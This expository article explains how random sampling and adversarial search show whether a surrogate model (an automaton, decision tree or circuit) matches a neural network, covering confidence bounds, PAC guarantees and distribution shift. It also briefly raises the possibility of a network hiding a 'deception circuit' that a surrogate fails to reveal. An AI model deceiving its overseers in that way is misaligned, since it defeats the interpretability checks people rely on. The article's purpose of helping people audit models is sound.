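# Random sampling and adversarial search as evidence that a surrogate matches a neural network

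## What it means for a surrogate to match a network

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts on examples until the outputs are correct. Anyone with access to the network can give it an input and read the output, but researchers can learn very little from the parameters about why the network produced that output. They therefore often build a surrogate, a simpler model that behaves like the network, and study that instead. Below, f is the network and g is the surrogate.

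People use the surrogate g to draw conclusions about the network f. An engineer finds a rule in g, or fails to find a dangerous one, and infers something about how f will behave. That inference is only as reliable as the match between g and f. Two common ways to test the match are to compare the models' outputs on randomly drawn inputs and to search for an input where their outputs differ. Authors use "match" in several senses, and what either test establishes depends on which one is meant.

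Common surrogates include finite automata, the oldest kind, and decision trees. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a long vector of numbers at each step. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it moves between a short list of states using a table of transitions, which a person can draw on paper. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, recover such automata from networks that accept or reject strings. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features and ends in a prediction. TREPAN, which *NN2Rules* (2022) uses as a baseline, treats the network as a black box and trains a tree on the labels it assigns.

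The third kind of surrogate, the circuit, is a subgraph of the network itself. It contains the components thought to perform some narrow task, and everything outside it is held fixed. A circuit can't compute anything until someone decides what the excluded components should output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's measured match to the network depends heavily on this decision. The paper tested the well-known circuit that the language model GPT-2 uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence about one person giving something to another. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied whether they replaced whole components or single connections, which values they put in, and at which word positions.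 The score changed each time, and the variant closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%. Each variant is best read as a different g, because a circuit diagram defines a surrogate only when combined with a rule for the excluded components.

Here, "match" refers only to the outputs of the surrogate g and the network f. Even a perfect match does not show that g is good at the task or that it works the way f does inside. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate tracks the network closely (a score of 0.9186) but predicts the true costs less accurately than the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so finding no "deception circuit" in a surrogate does not show that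 the network lacks one.

### Disagreement and tolerance

A disagreement is an input x on which f and g give different answers. For models that output labels this is simple enough: the labels differ. For models that output numbers, it takes a tolerance τ, and x is a disagreement when

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ > τ,

where the bars stand for some chosen measure of distance. Both versions are standard in work on proving networks equivalent. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) sets them side by side, one requiring a small output gap and the other requiring the same top-ranked label. The disagreement set D collects every disagreement in the domain under discussion.

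The two versions can give quite different results for the same pair of models. Suppose f scores several possible actions and takes the highest, and g gets every score right to within e. If f's top score exceeds its second-highest by more than 2e, g must pick the same action, because its top score can be at most e lower and any other score at most e higher. If the lead is smaller, the same error may change the choice. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) applies this test to held-out inputs on three tasks. On the task with the weakest results, the margin was wide enough to guarantee the same decision for about 80% of inputs, while the decisions actually agreed on about 95%. They agreed on every guaranteed input, but also on roughly four in five of the others, so a score tolerance strict enough to guarantee the same decision will also flag many inputs where the decisions agree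 anyway.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests circuits including one that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where any larger two-digit number is acceptable. The components outside the circuit are given values from a second, "corrupted" sentence with a different year, so each test input is a pair of sentences. The paper measures the gap between the circuit's predictions and the network's by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Across one million pairs, the median gap was 2.07, the 99th percentile 4.23 and the maximum 5.31. If τ is 2, about half of the pairs count as disagreements. If it is 4.23, one in a hundred do, and if it is 5.31, none in the sample do. When only the most likely completion is compared, the circuit agrees with the network even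 on the ten worst pairs.

The large gaps occur because the worst pairs combine a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid completions, with a corrupted year of 01, which allows nearly all of them. Whether these gaps count as a failure of the circuit depends on whether the user cares about the whole distribution or only the top answer. The tester has to choose the tolerance τ based on that use before running the test, because a tester who picks τ after seeing the gaps can get almost any result.

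Average scores can also hide disagreement on single inputs. On the GPT-2 naming task, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit reproduces the network's preference fairly well on average but badly on many individual prompts, with recovery on a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Because overshoot on one prompt cancels undershoot on another, average recovery can be close to 100% even when many prompts lie in D.

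### Domain, distribution and rate

How often f and g disagree depends on the reference distribution P, from which test inputs are drawn. The disagreement rate, P(D), is the probability that an input drawn from P lies in D. Papers on decision trees usually report its complement, called fidelity, which *NN2Rules* defines as the fraction of test instances on which surrogate and network make the same prediction. The average fidelity of 89% in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) is equivalent to an estimated disagreement rate of 11%, where P is whatever process produced the evaluation examples. *NN2Rules* also computes fidelity on only the test instances that the network gets wrong, because people often use explanations for debugging. This changes P but not the models, and the disagreement rate may change as a result.

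A surrogate's measured agreement with a network can depend heavily on which strings are tested, as experiments by Weiss and colleagues show. They trained a network to recognise strings with balanced parentheses over an alphabet of 26 letters and the two brackets, then extracted an automaton from it, using random strings to look for mistakes. Random sampling found two counterexamples, then no more before the 400-second limit. The resulting automaton could handle brackets nested only two deep, and it agreed with the network on 87% of the network's training strings. Random strings are rarely balanced, so the network rejects nearly all of them, and so does a crude automaton. The training set revealed more disagreement because it contained many balanced strings, some nested eleven deep.

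Similar gaps appear when the test inputs differ from the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on nested brackets of twenty types. They then simplified one attention layer, which determines how much each earlier symbol matters for the next prediction, by reducing its internal vectors to as few as four dimensions. On bracket arrangements like those in training, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model deviated from it considerably. A different simplification, which put all the attention on the single highest-scoring symbol, still matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements and diverged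 only at greater nesting depths, where it slightly outperformed the original.

So a rate is close to meaningless without its input distribution P, and the choice of P needs justification. Often nobody knows the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use, and the test set is a convenient substitute.

### Three claims that go by the name of faithfulness

With these terms in place, the sentence "g is faithful to f" can stand for three separate claims.

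The rate claim is that P(D) ≤ ε for a stated distribution P and bound ε. It allows disagreements if they are rare under P. Testers don't observe the rate directly. They draw n inputs independently from P, and if none shows a disagreement (a clean sample), the sample supports the claim at some confidence 1 − δ, where the error probability δ depends on n and ε.

The search claim is that a particular search, run with a particular budget, found no disagreement. It has little content unless the search and its budget are specified. The relevant searches are directed, or adversarial, meaning they choose each new input to try to make f and g disagree. Weiss and colleagues built one that compares the proposed automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states. Whenever the two conflict, it runs the network to see which is wrong, so every counterexample it returns is a real disagreement between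 the network and the automaton. When the comparison ends without a conflict, the procedure accepts the automaton, though they note that this "does not guarantee" that the network and automaton are equivalent.

The universal claim is that the surrogate and the network do not disagree anywhere in a stated domain. For circuits, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the outputs of circuit and network to stay within the tolerance at every point of a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of some given images. Among circuits that had passed a check on sampled inputs, the share that met this stricter standard ranged from 46.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, down to 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. Settling the universal claim takes an exhaustive check, by enumeration or by proof. *Revisiting Differential Verification*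 (2024) proves that this problem is coNP-complete for label agreement between two networks of a common type, so in practice the computation required can grow very rapidly with network size.

The universal claim is the strongest. If D is empty, the disagreement rate is zero under every distribution on that domain, and every search confined to the domain must fail, whatever its budget, provided it confirms its finds by running both models. The reverse implications hold only in special cases. A rate claim implies the universal claim when the domain is finite and P gives every input a probability greater than ε, because even one disagreement would then break the bound. A search claim implies it when the search has visited every input.

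Neither the rate claim nor the search claim implies the other. Even if f and g disagree on only one in a billion inputs drawn from P, a search can still find a disagreement, because it does not draw its inputs from P. A failed search does not put an upper limit on the disagreement rate either, since a search that stops after one input will usually fail even if f and g disagree on a third of the domain. The failure of a better search is better evidence, but how much better is an empirical question about that search, and the failure alone does not provide a probability.

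A single confirmed disagreement refutes the universal claim, but it normally doesn't refute the rate claim, because one input may have almost no probability under P. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same counterexample shows that the surrogate is broken, and both can be right about the claim they had in mind.

### A 40-bit example

A small artificial case makes the differences exact. Let the inputs be strings of 40 bits, of which there are 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. Choose 24 of the 40 positions and fix a pattern of zeros and ones for them. The models f and g disagree on a string exactly when all 24 of those key bits match the pattern. The other 16 bits are free, so D has 2^16 = 65,536 members. Under uniform sampling the disagreement rate is

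2^16 / 2^40 = 2^−24,

or about 6 in 100 million. A tester can run both models on any string and compare the outputs, but knows neither the positions nor the pattern.

The example has two versions with the same D but different surroundings. Here k(x) is the number of key bits that the string x matches. Both models output a single number, and the tolerance is τ = 0.97.

| Version | Output gap between f and g | Gap with 23 of 24 key bits matching | Gap with all 24 matching |
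|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 unless k(x) = 24, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded | k(x)/24 | about 0.958 | 1 |

In the graded version, the outputs differ slightly on almost every string, but the difference exceeds the tolerance only when all 24 bits match. Lowering τ to 0.95 makes the strings with 23 matching bits disagreements as well. There are 24 ways to miss exactly one bit, so D becomes 25 times as large, at 1,638,400 strings. In the flat version, D does not change.

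Domain and distribution matter just as much. If the domain is restricted to strings in which one chosen key bit is wrong, which make up half of all possible inputs, D is empty and the universal claim is true. The same two models have a disagreement rate of 0.9^24, about 8%, if the strings in actual use come from a source that independently sets each key bit to its pattern value with probability 0.9.

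In both versions, the rate claim with ε at one in ten million is true for uniform sampling over all 40-bit strings, and the universal claim over those strings is false. The versions differ on the search claim. In the graded version, a search that flips one bit at a time can use the gap to check whether a flip brought it closer to a disagreement. In the flat version, the gap is zero at every string outside D, including those one bit away from D.

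## Bounding the disagreement rate from random samples

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution P, runs the network f and the surrogate g on each, and finds no disagreement. The true disagreement rate P(D) may still be above zero. A sample of this size will show no disagreement about 82% of the time if f and g disagree on one input in 5,000, but practically never if they disagree on one in 50. Finding no disagreement therefore rules out large rates but not small ones, and a short calculation gives the boundary between them.

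### The clean-sample bound

Let p stand for the disagreement rate P(D). A single draw misses D with probability 1 − p, and since the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p exceeds ε, this is smaller than (1 − ε)^n. The tester wants a surrogate with a rate above ε to slip through with probability at most δ, so n has to be large enough that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)). The denominator is always slightly larger than ε, so the simpler condition

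n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

is also sufficient, and for small ε it costs almost no extra draws.

Solving for ε instead gives the bound on the disagreement rate that n clean draws support, which is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. The rule is familiar in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for samples larger than 30. For smaller samples it overstates the bound somewhat (30% instead of 26% for ten clean draws), so it errs on the side of caution.

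The usual confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, isn't useful when the sample contains no disagreements, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies with no adverse events often leave out the interval because the usual approximate methods don't apply.

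The exact sample sizes are as follows.

| Rate bound ε | Clean draws needed at 95% | Clean draws needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more draws, while lowering the bound ε on the disagreement rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of possible inputs or the complexity of the surrogate, so 299 draws give the same bound for a tiny recurrent network and a large language model.

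The draws must be independent, though. A thousand prompts built from ten templates may provide little more information than ten prompts, because f and g may agree or disagree on every prompt from a given template.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a surrogate's disagreement rate exceeds ε, the procedure produces a clean sample at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a surrogate with a clean sample has a 95% probability of having a rate below ε. That probability also depends on how many of the surrogates people test have rates above ε.

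Suppose a team tests 1,000 surrogates, each with a true disagreement rate of 1.1%, on 299 random draws each. About 37 of them will show no disagreements, and the team will report with 95% confidence that each of those has a rate of at most 1%. All 37 reports will be false, but the 95% guarantee still holds because fewer than 5% of the surrogates whose rate exceeds 1% passed the test.

Treating the bound as an estimate would also be a mistake, because the true rate may be far lower. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on one input in a billion would be expected to show no disagreements in 299 samples, but the bound would still be 1%. A similar problem arises in drug safety, where regulators' guidance applies the rule of three to some side effects that appear only after a drug is on the market. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that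 this can make a reaction nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

### Samples that contain disagreements

Often the sample isn't clean. The same reasoning still works, with the probability of no disagreements replaced by the probability of k or fewer. For each possible rate p, the tester calculates how likely n draws are to contain at most k disagreements. The upper limit is the largest p for which that probability is still at least δ, which means solving

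Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. With k = 0 this is just (1 − p)^n = δ again. Statisticians know the result as the Clopper-Pearson limit. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, apply it to disagreements between two models under the name "binomial tail inversion", and remark that no tighter bound is possible, because it uses the exact binomial probabilities.

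If 1,000 random draws produce 3 disagreements, the observed rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.774%, the chances of seeing exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 disagreements would be about 0.0004, 0.0033, 0.0129 and 0.0334, which add up to 0.05. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore 0.774%, compared with an upper limit of 0.3% for a sample of the same size with no disagreements. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows an error probability of 2.5% on each side, and for this sample it runs from 0.06% to 0.87%.

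A tester who corrects g on the three inputs where it disagreed with the network can't then report the other 997 draws as a clean sample, because the corrected g is a new surrogate and the same set of draws was used to correct it.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more draws

Some papers size their samples with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities can stray from its true mean. To guarantee that the observed rate lies within ε of the true rate, in either direction, with confidence 1 − δ, it requires

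n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) used this formula in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* for a random-sampling baseline that checked whether a network accepted strings that a specification forbids. They set both ε and δ to 0.0005. At those values, Hoeffding's formula gives about 16.6 million draws, compared with about 15,200 for the clean-sample bound.

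Most of the difference is a factor of 1/(2ε), here 1,000. Hoeffding's guarantee is also two-sided, which puts a 2 inside the logarithm and adds about 9%. The larger factor arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true rate, including rates near one half, where the observed rate varies most. The typical error there is 1/(2√n), and getting it below ε takes a number of draws proportional to 1/ε². When the true rate is close to ε, the typical error is only about √(ε/n), and a number proportional to 1/ε is enough. Thousands of draws without a disagreement already rule out a rate near one half for practical purposes, so a tester who has seen them doesn't need the extra draws that cover that case.

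In practice the baseline rarely came near 16.6 million draws. Sampling found a forbidden string in 122 of 138 test cases, and every run had a ten-minute limit, so the average was 286,063 queries to the network. When there is no forbidden string to find, the tester has to make all 16.6 million draws before claiming anything.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any bounded quantity, such as the output gap between f and g, whereas Clopper-Pearson requires a count, such as the number of disagreements. Tighter bounds exist for small averages. Bazinet and colleagues use a Chernoff-type bound, which tightens as the observed average approaches zero.

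### Surrogates fitted to the sample

The calculations above hold only if g is fixed before the sample is drawn. A lookup table that stores f's answers on the n sampled inputs and gives arbitrary answers on all others agrees with f on the whole sample, but its disagreement rate on new inputs could be close to 100%.

The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample after g is final. This is often easier with surrogates than elsewhere in machine learning, because the tester can label the new inputs by running f on them, without human labelers.

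When fresh inputs are scarce, the tester can reuse the sample and pay for it in the bound. Suppose the fitting procedure picks g from a finite class H of candidates, listed in advance. Moore and Williams (2003), in *PAC learning*, call a candidate "consistent" if it makes no errors on the sample and "bad" if its true error rate exceeds ε. Any one bad candidate is consistent with probability below (1 − ε)^n. The chance that at least one of them is consistent is at most the sum of their individual chances, so it is below |H|(1 − ε)^n, where |H| is the number of candidates. Requiring this to be at most δ leads to

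n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of |H|. There are about 10^23 transition tables for a ten-state automaton that reads two symbols, but ln|H| is only about 53. For a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the requirement therefore rises from 299 draws to about 5,600. A tester who can get a fresh sample still needs only 299.

Bazinet and colleagues measured what reuse costs. Their aim was to bound the network's own error rate, and they get there through the surrogate. If f is wrong on an input, then either g is wrong there too or f and g disagree, so

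error of f ≤ error of g + disagreement rate.

They bound the error of the surrogate g with existing theory, which works well for simple models and poorly for large networks. They bound the disagreement rate with the Clopper-Pearson limit on held-out inputs, which need no labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best surrogate gave an error bound of 1.79% for a network whose test error was 0.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, the bound was 17.36% for a test error of 5.84%. These bounds are loose, but one earlier method gave 87% and 91% for the same networks, about the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

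The best surrogate was a network of the same design trained on a random part of the training data. The paper attributes its advantage to computing its error bound on data it hadn't trained on, so the bound needed no complexity penalty. In another experiment, the surrogates trained on the inputs later used to measure disagreement, so the bound had to include a penalty for the length of the surrogate's description, which takes the place of ln|H|. For a version of GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 on a loss that can't exceed 0.18, while the measured test loss was 0.010. The penalty was so large that the best bound came from a surrogate with a short description and rather poor predictions.

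### Successive surrogates and Angluin's correction

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately correct" means that the disagreement rate is at most ε, and "probably" means that the procedure meets this standard with probability at least 1 − δ. Leslie Valiant introduced the criterion in 1984 for algorithms that learn from random examples. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, connected it with algorithms that learn by asking questions, including whether a proposed answer is exactly right. No human expert can be relied on to answer that question, so she replaced it with a check against random examples. The algorithm revises its proposal if it finds a counterexample among them, and otherwise accepts the proposal and stops.

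In one of Angluin's examples, a learner must identify a single unknown string of n bits. An exact learner that can only propose strings and be told whether each is right needs up to 2^n − 1 proposals, while a PAC learner needs a number of random draws proportional to n. If none of the draws is the target, the PAC learner names any string it hasn't yet seen. That answer is almost certainly wrong, but it counts as approximately correct because both the named string and the target are very unlikely to be drawn.

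Methods that extract automata from networks use the same loop, with f's outputs as the answers to its questions. They build an automaton, test it on random strings, repair it when it disagrees with f on a string, and test again. Each test gives a bad surrogate another chance to pass by luck. If 20 bad surrogates are tested in turn and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

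Angluin's solution is to make each test stricter than the one before. In the form that Khmelnitsky and colleagues adopt, the i-th surrogate has to survive

n_i = (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2) / ε

fresh draws. A surrogate with a rate above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on never exceeds δ, so the guarantee holds however many surrogates the loop goes through. At ε = δ = 0.0005 the first test takes about 16,600 draws and every later one takes about 1,400 more than its predecessor. The tenth needs about 29,100. That is a modest price for not having to know in advance how many rounds there will be.

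### An acceptance test for register automata

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a few memory cells that store numbers from a sequence so that it can compare them with later ones. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extract such automata from networks that classify sequences of numbers, for instance by whether a series of prices keeps reaching higher peaks and higher troughs, in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*. The search that proposes the surrogate is heuristic and guarantees nothing about it, so the user can rely only on the acceptance test that follows.

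The test draws 600 fresh inputs and allows at most 30 disagreements, or 5%. The sample size comes from the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) draws, with δ and the slack ε both set to 0.05. A surrogate that passes therefore has a disagreement rate of at most 10%, at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 30 disagreements in 600 draws is tighter, at about 6.7%.

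To pass, the surrogate must also be stable. On each input where the two models agree, an exact algorithm looks for a nearby sequence on which the automaton changes its label. If the network also changes its label there, the procedure reports that the network is unstable. If the network keeps its label, the new sequence is a disagreement, and the procedure adds it to the examples the search learns from. The procedure accepts a surrogate only when none of the 600 draws leads to a label change in the automaton, so Hong and colleagues can use the clean-sample bound. With 95% confidence, the models agree but the automaton is unstable on at most about 0.5% of inputs.

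The loop may run for ten rounds, with new draws in each. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers a single round, and that ten rounds at δ = 0.05 can add up to a 50% chance of wrongly accepting a surrogate on agreement alone. Dividing δ by ten would restore 95% confidence but raise the sample to 1,060 draws per round, and the experiments kept to 600. Those 600 draws are still enough, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound. A surrogate with a disagreement rate above 10% has a probability below one in 20,000 of showing 30 or fewer disagreements in 600 draws, so the total over ten rounds is below one in 2,000.

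The experiments covered 190 combinations of task, network and definition of "nearby". The procedure accepted a surrogate in 38 of them and found the network unstable in 142. The remaining 10 were inconclusive, and in seven of those the automaton still had more than 30 disagreements after the last round. Accepted surrogates agreed with the network on at least 95.2% of the test draws, with a median of 99.6%. These results apply to the distribution that generated the draws, and the paper states that an accepted automaton may not be faithful on other sequences.

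### Putting a prior on the rate

Unlike the methods so far, a Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to the disagreement rate itself. The tester starts with a prior distribution over possible rates, updates it on the sample, and can then say that the rate is below some value with 95% probability, which is the statement people tend to want.

The usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose density at rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(a, b) carries about as much information as having already seen a + b draws, of which a were disagreements. After n draws with no disagreement, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n).

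A tester with no strong opinion might choose a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean draws, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below roughly 3/(n + 1), almost exactly the rule of three. This match is reassuring but a little misleading, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Statisticians use several priors to express ignorance, and these give different limits when the count is zero. Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice, gives a limit of about 1.9/n. As a and b both approach zero, so does the limit. With more agreements and disagreements in the sample, the choice of prior would hardly matter, but a clean sample has no disagreements to offset the prior's influence.

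These priors are also hard to believe because they are symmetric, so each puts half its probability on rates above 50%. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues replace the flat prior with one that has the old agent's risk as its mean and puts 95% of its probability below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

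Much of that improvement comes from the prior, which alone gave an upper limit of 0.75% before any patient received the agent. That is already lower than the rule of three could reach with all 167 patients. Such a prior may be reasonable for a new drug in a familiar class. For a surrogate, the comparable evidence would be the disagreement rates of earlier surrogates that the same method extracted from similar networks. Without that evidence, a tester who uses an optimistic prior is assuming most of the conclusion, and someone who doesn't share the prior has little reason to accept the result. The clean-sample bound is weaker but doesn't require agreement on a prior. A Beta prior also gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so it can't represent the belief that f and g may agree everywhere.

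Winkler and colleagues have a second objection, which applies even to people who never use priors. A cautious bound can have the opposite effect when used in a later calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. Treating that limit as the actual rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% obtained with an informed prior and the mean of the updated distribution. An engineer who treats a 95% limit on the disagreement rate as the actual rate in a later calculation runs the same risk.

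### A million draws in the 40-bit example

In the 40-bit example, the disagreement rate under uniform sampling is 2^−24, or about 0.06 in a million. A tester who draws a million strings hits D at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 2^−24)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.058,

about 6%. The other 94% of the time the sample is clean, and the tester reports a rate of at most 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The report is true, with room to spare, since the actual rate is fifty times lower. A tester who does hit D, once, can report at most 4.7 in a million, which is also true, and has in addition refuted the universal claim.

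The claim that the rate is at most one in ten million is also true, but much harder to establish. It takes about 30 million draws with no disagreements, and only 17% of samples that size contain no inputs from D. A single disagreement raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in ten million. Most testers who try to certify the claim with a sample of this size will therefore fail, because the actual rate is too close to the bound.

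The tester needs about 50 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting D at least once. This number is the same for the flat and graded versions because the test records only whether the output gap exceeds the tolerance, not how large the gap is.

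## What a low disagreement rate leaves open

A tester who draws 3,000 inputs from P and sees no disagreement can report, at 95% confidence, that the surrogate g disagrees with the network f on at most 0.1% of inputs. This bound is enough for many purposes, but it is much less informative about other things users often want to know: whether the surrogate will fail at some point in a year of heavy use, on a new kind of input, or when someone is trying to make it fail, and how bad the failure would be.

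### Heavy use

At a disagreement rate of 0.1%, a million uses produce about 1,000 disagreements. The 3,000 clean draws are consistent with that many disagreements, and also with none. For a 99% chance of no disagreements in a million uses, the rate has to be about one in 100 million or lower. Supporting such a rate at 95% confidence takes about 300 million clean draws, or about 300 times the number of uses the test is meant to cover.

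Engineers who certify software for aircraft and reactors met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^−9. A program that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing ten copies at once, which is about as many as budgets allow, would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years. If the program processes ten inputs a second, the limit is 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, and the clean-sample formula requires about 10^15 draws.

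Repairing the program and extrapolating from its improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

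In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argue that testing can't establish failure rates this low. In a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior, after n clean draws, the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. For a 99% probability of no failures, the future use can be only about 1% as long as the test. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood began asking about the sales claim that Airbus's computerised flight controls had a 10^−9 probability of catastrophic failure per flight. That figure was a requirement, and Littlewood wanted to know how the company had established that the system met it.

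Surrogates are easier to test than flight software because a tester can often run f and g offline and in parallel, and needs to know only whether they agree, not which answer is correct. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing falls to 1.3 years. Bounding the disagreement rate at one in a billion requires about 3 billion random inputs with no disagreements. That would take three and a half days at 10,000 comparisons a second, which may be realistic for a tiny network, but 95 years at one a second.

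### Inputs from another source

Let Q be the distribution of inputs in actual use, which may differ from the distribution P used in the test. If Q never gives any set of inputs more than c times the probability that P gives it, then

Q(D) ≤ c · P(D) ≤ cε.

Suppose 2% of the test prompts were about code, but half of the prompts in use are, and nothing else has changed. Then c is 25, and a bound of 0.1% becomes 2.5%. The actual disagreement rate increases by the full factor of 25 if all the disagreements are on code prompts.

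The 40-bit example shows how large c can get. Suppose the test draws strings uniformly, but the strings in use come from the source that favours the pattern, where the disagreement rate is about 8%. Then c is (0.9/0.5)^24, or about 1.3 million, and the strings in D are exactly the ones whose probability increases by that factor. A million uniform draws with no disagreements give an ε of 3 in a million, so the bound cε is about 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A tester who sampled from the new source instead would find a disagreement after about 13 draws on average.

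If Q produces inputs that P never does, no finite c exists. The test then places no limit on the disagreement rate among those inputs, so the surrogate could disagree with the network on all of them. If they make up 1% of use, the bound on the overall disagreement rate can't be lower than 1%.

The bracket experiments of Friedman and colleagues are an example of this, because their test set was limited to familiar bracket arrangements, so unfamiliar ones had zero probability of appearing. They found a similar effect in networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these networks on Java functions, simplified one attention head (part of an attention layer) at a time, and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's wherever the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest when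 the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seems to do this copying, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

No gap was visible on Java functions nested more deeply than any in the training data, even though no finite c exists there either. A surrogate may therefore still work without the guarantee that c would provide. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to fit the surrogate, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and loses features that vary less but that the network needs on unfamiliar inputs. Fitting the surrogate to more varied data might therefore narrow the gap. Their networks were small, and they simplified only one component at a time, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in larger networks.

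A circuit found with one wording of a task may omit most of what the network uses for another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The prompts came from several templates with fixed wording, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. Low overlap doesn't prove that outputs will differ, but they did in one reported case, where an intervention that used one prompt's circuit to make plural verbs more likely made singular verbs more likely on another prompt.

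### Inputs that someone selects

A change of source may move inputs towards D or away from it, but selection can push them towards D systematically. If a program draws N candidates from P and keeps the one that scores best on some criterion, the winner can lie in D only if at least one candidate does. The probability of this is at most N times P(D), so c = N. With a rate bound of 0.1%, picking the best of 16 candidates raises the bound to 1.6%, and picking the best of 1,000 raises it to 100%, which is uninformative.

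The criterion determines how close the actual rate comes to this limit. Suppose a team uses the surrogate g to predict whether the network f will behave safely on each of many proposed tasks, then picks the most profitable task that g predicts is safe. If unsafe tasks tend to be more profitable, the chosen task will often be one that g misclassifies, so the team unintentionally selects for g's errors.

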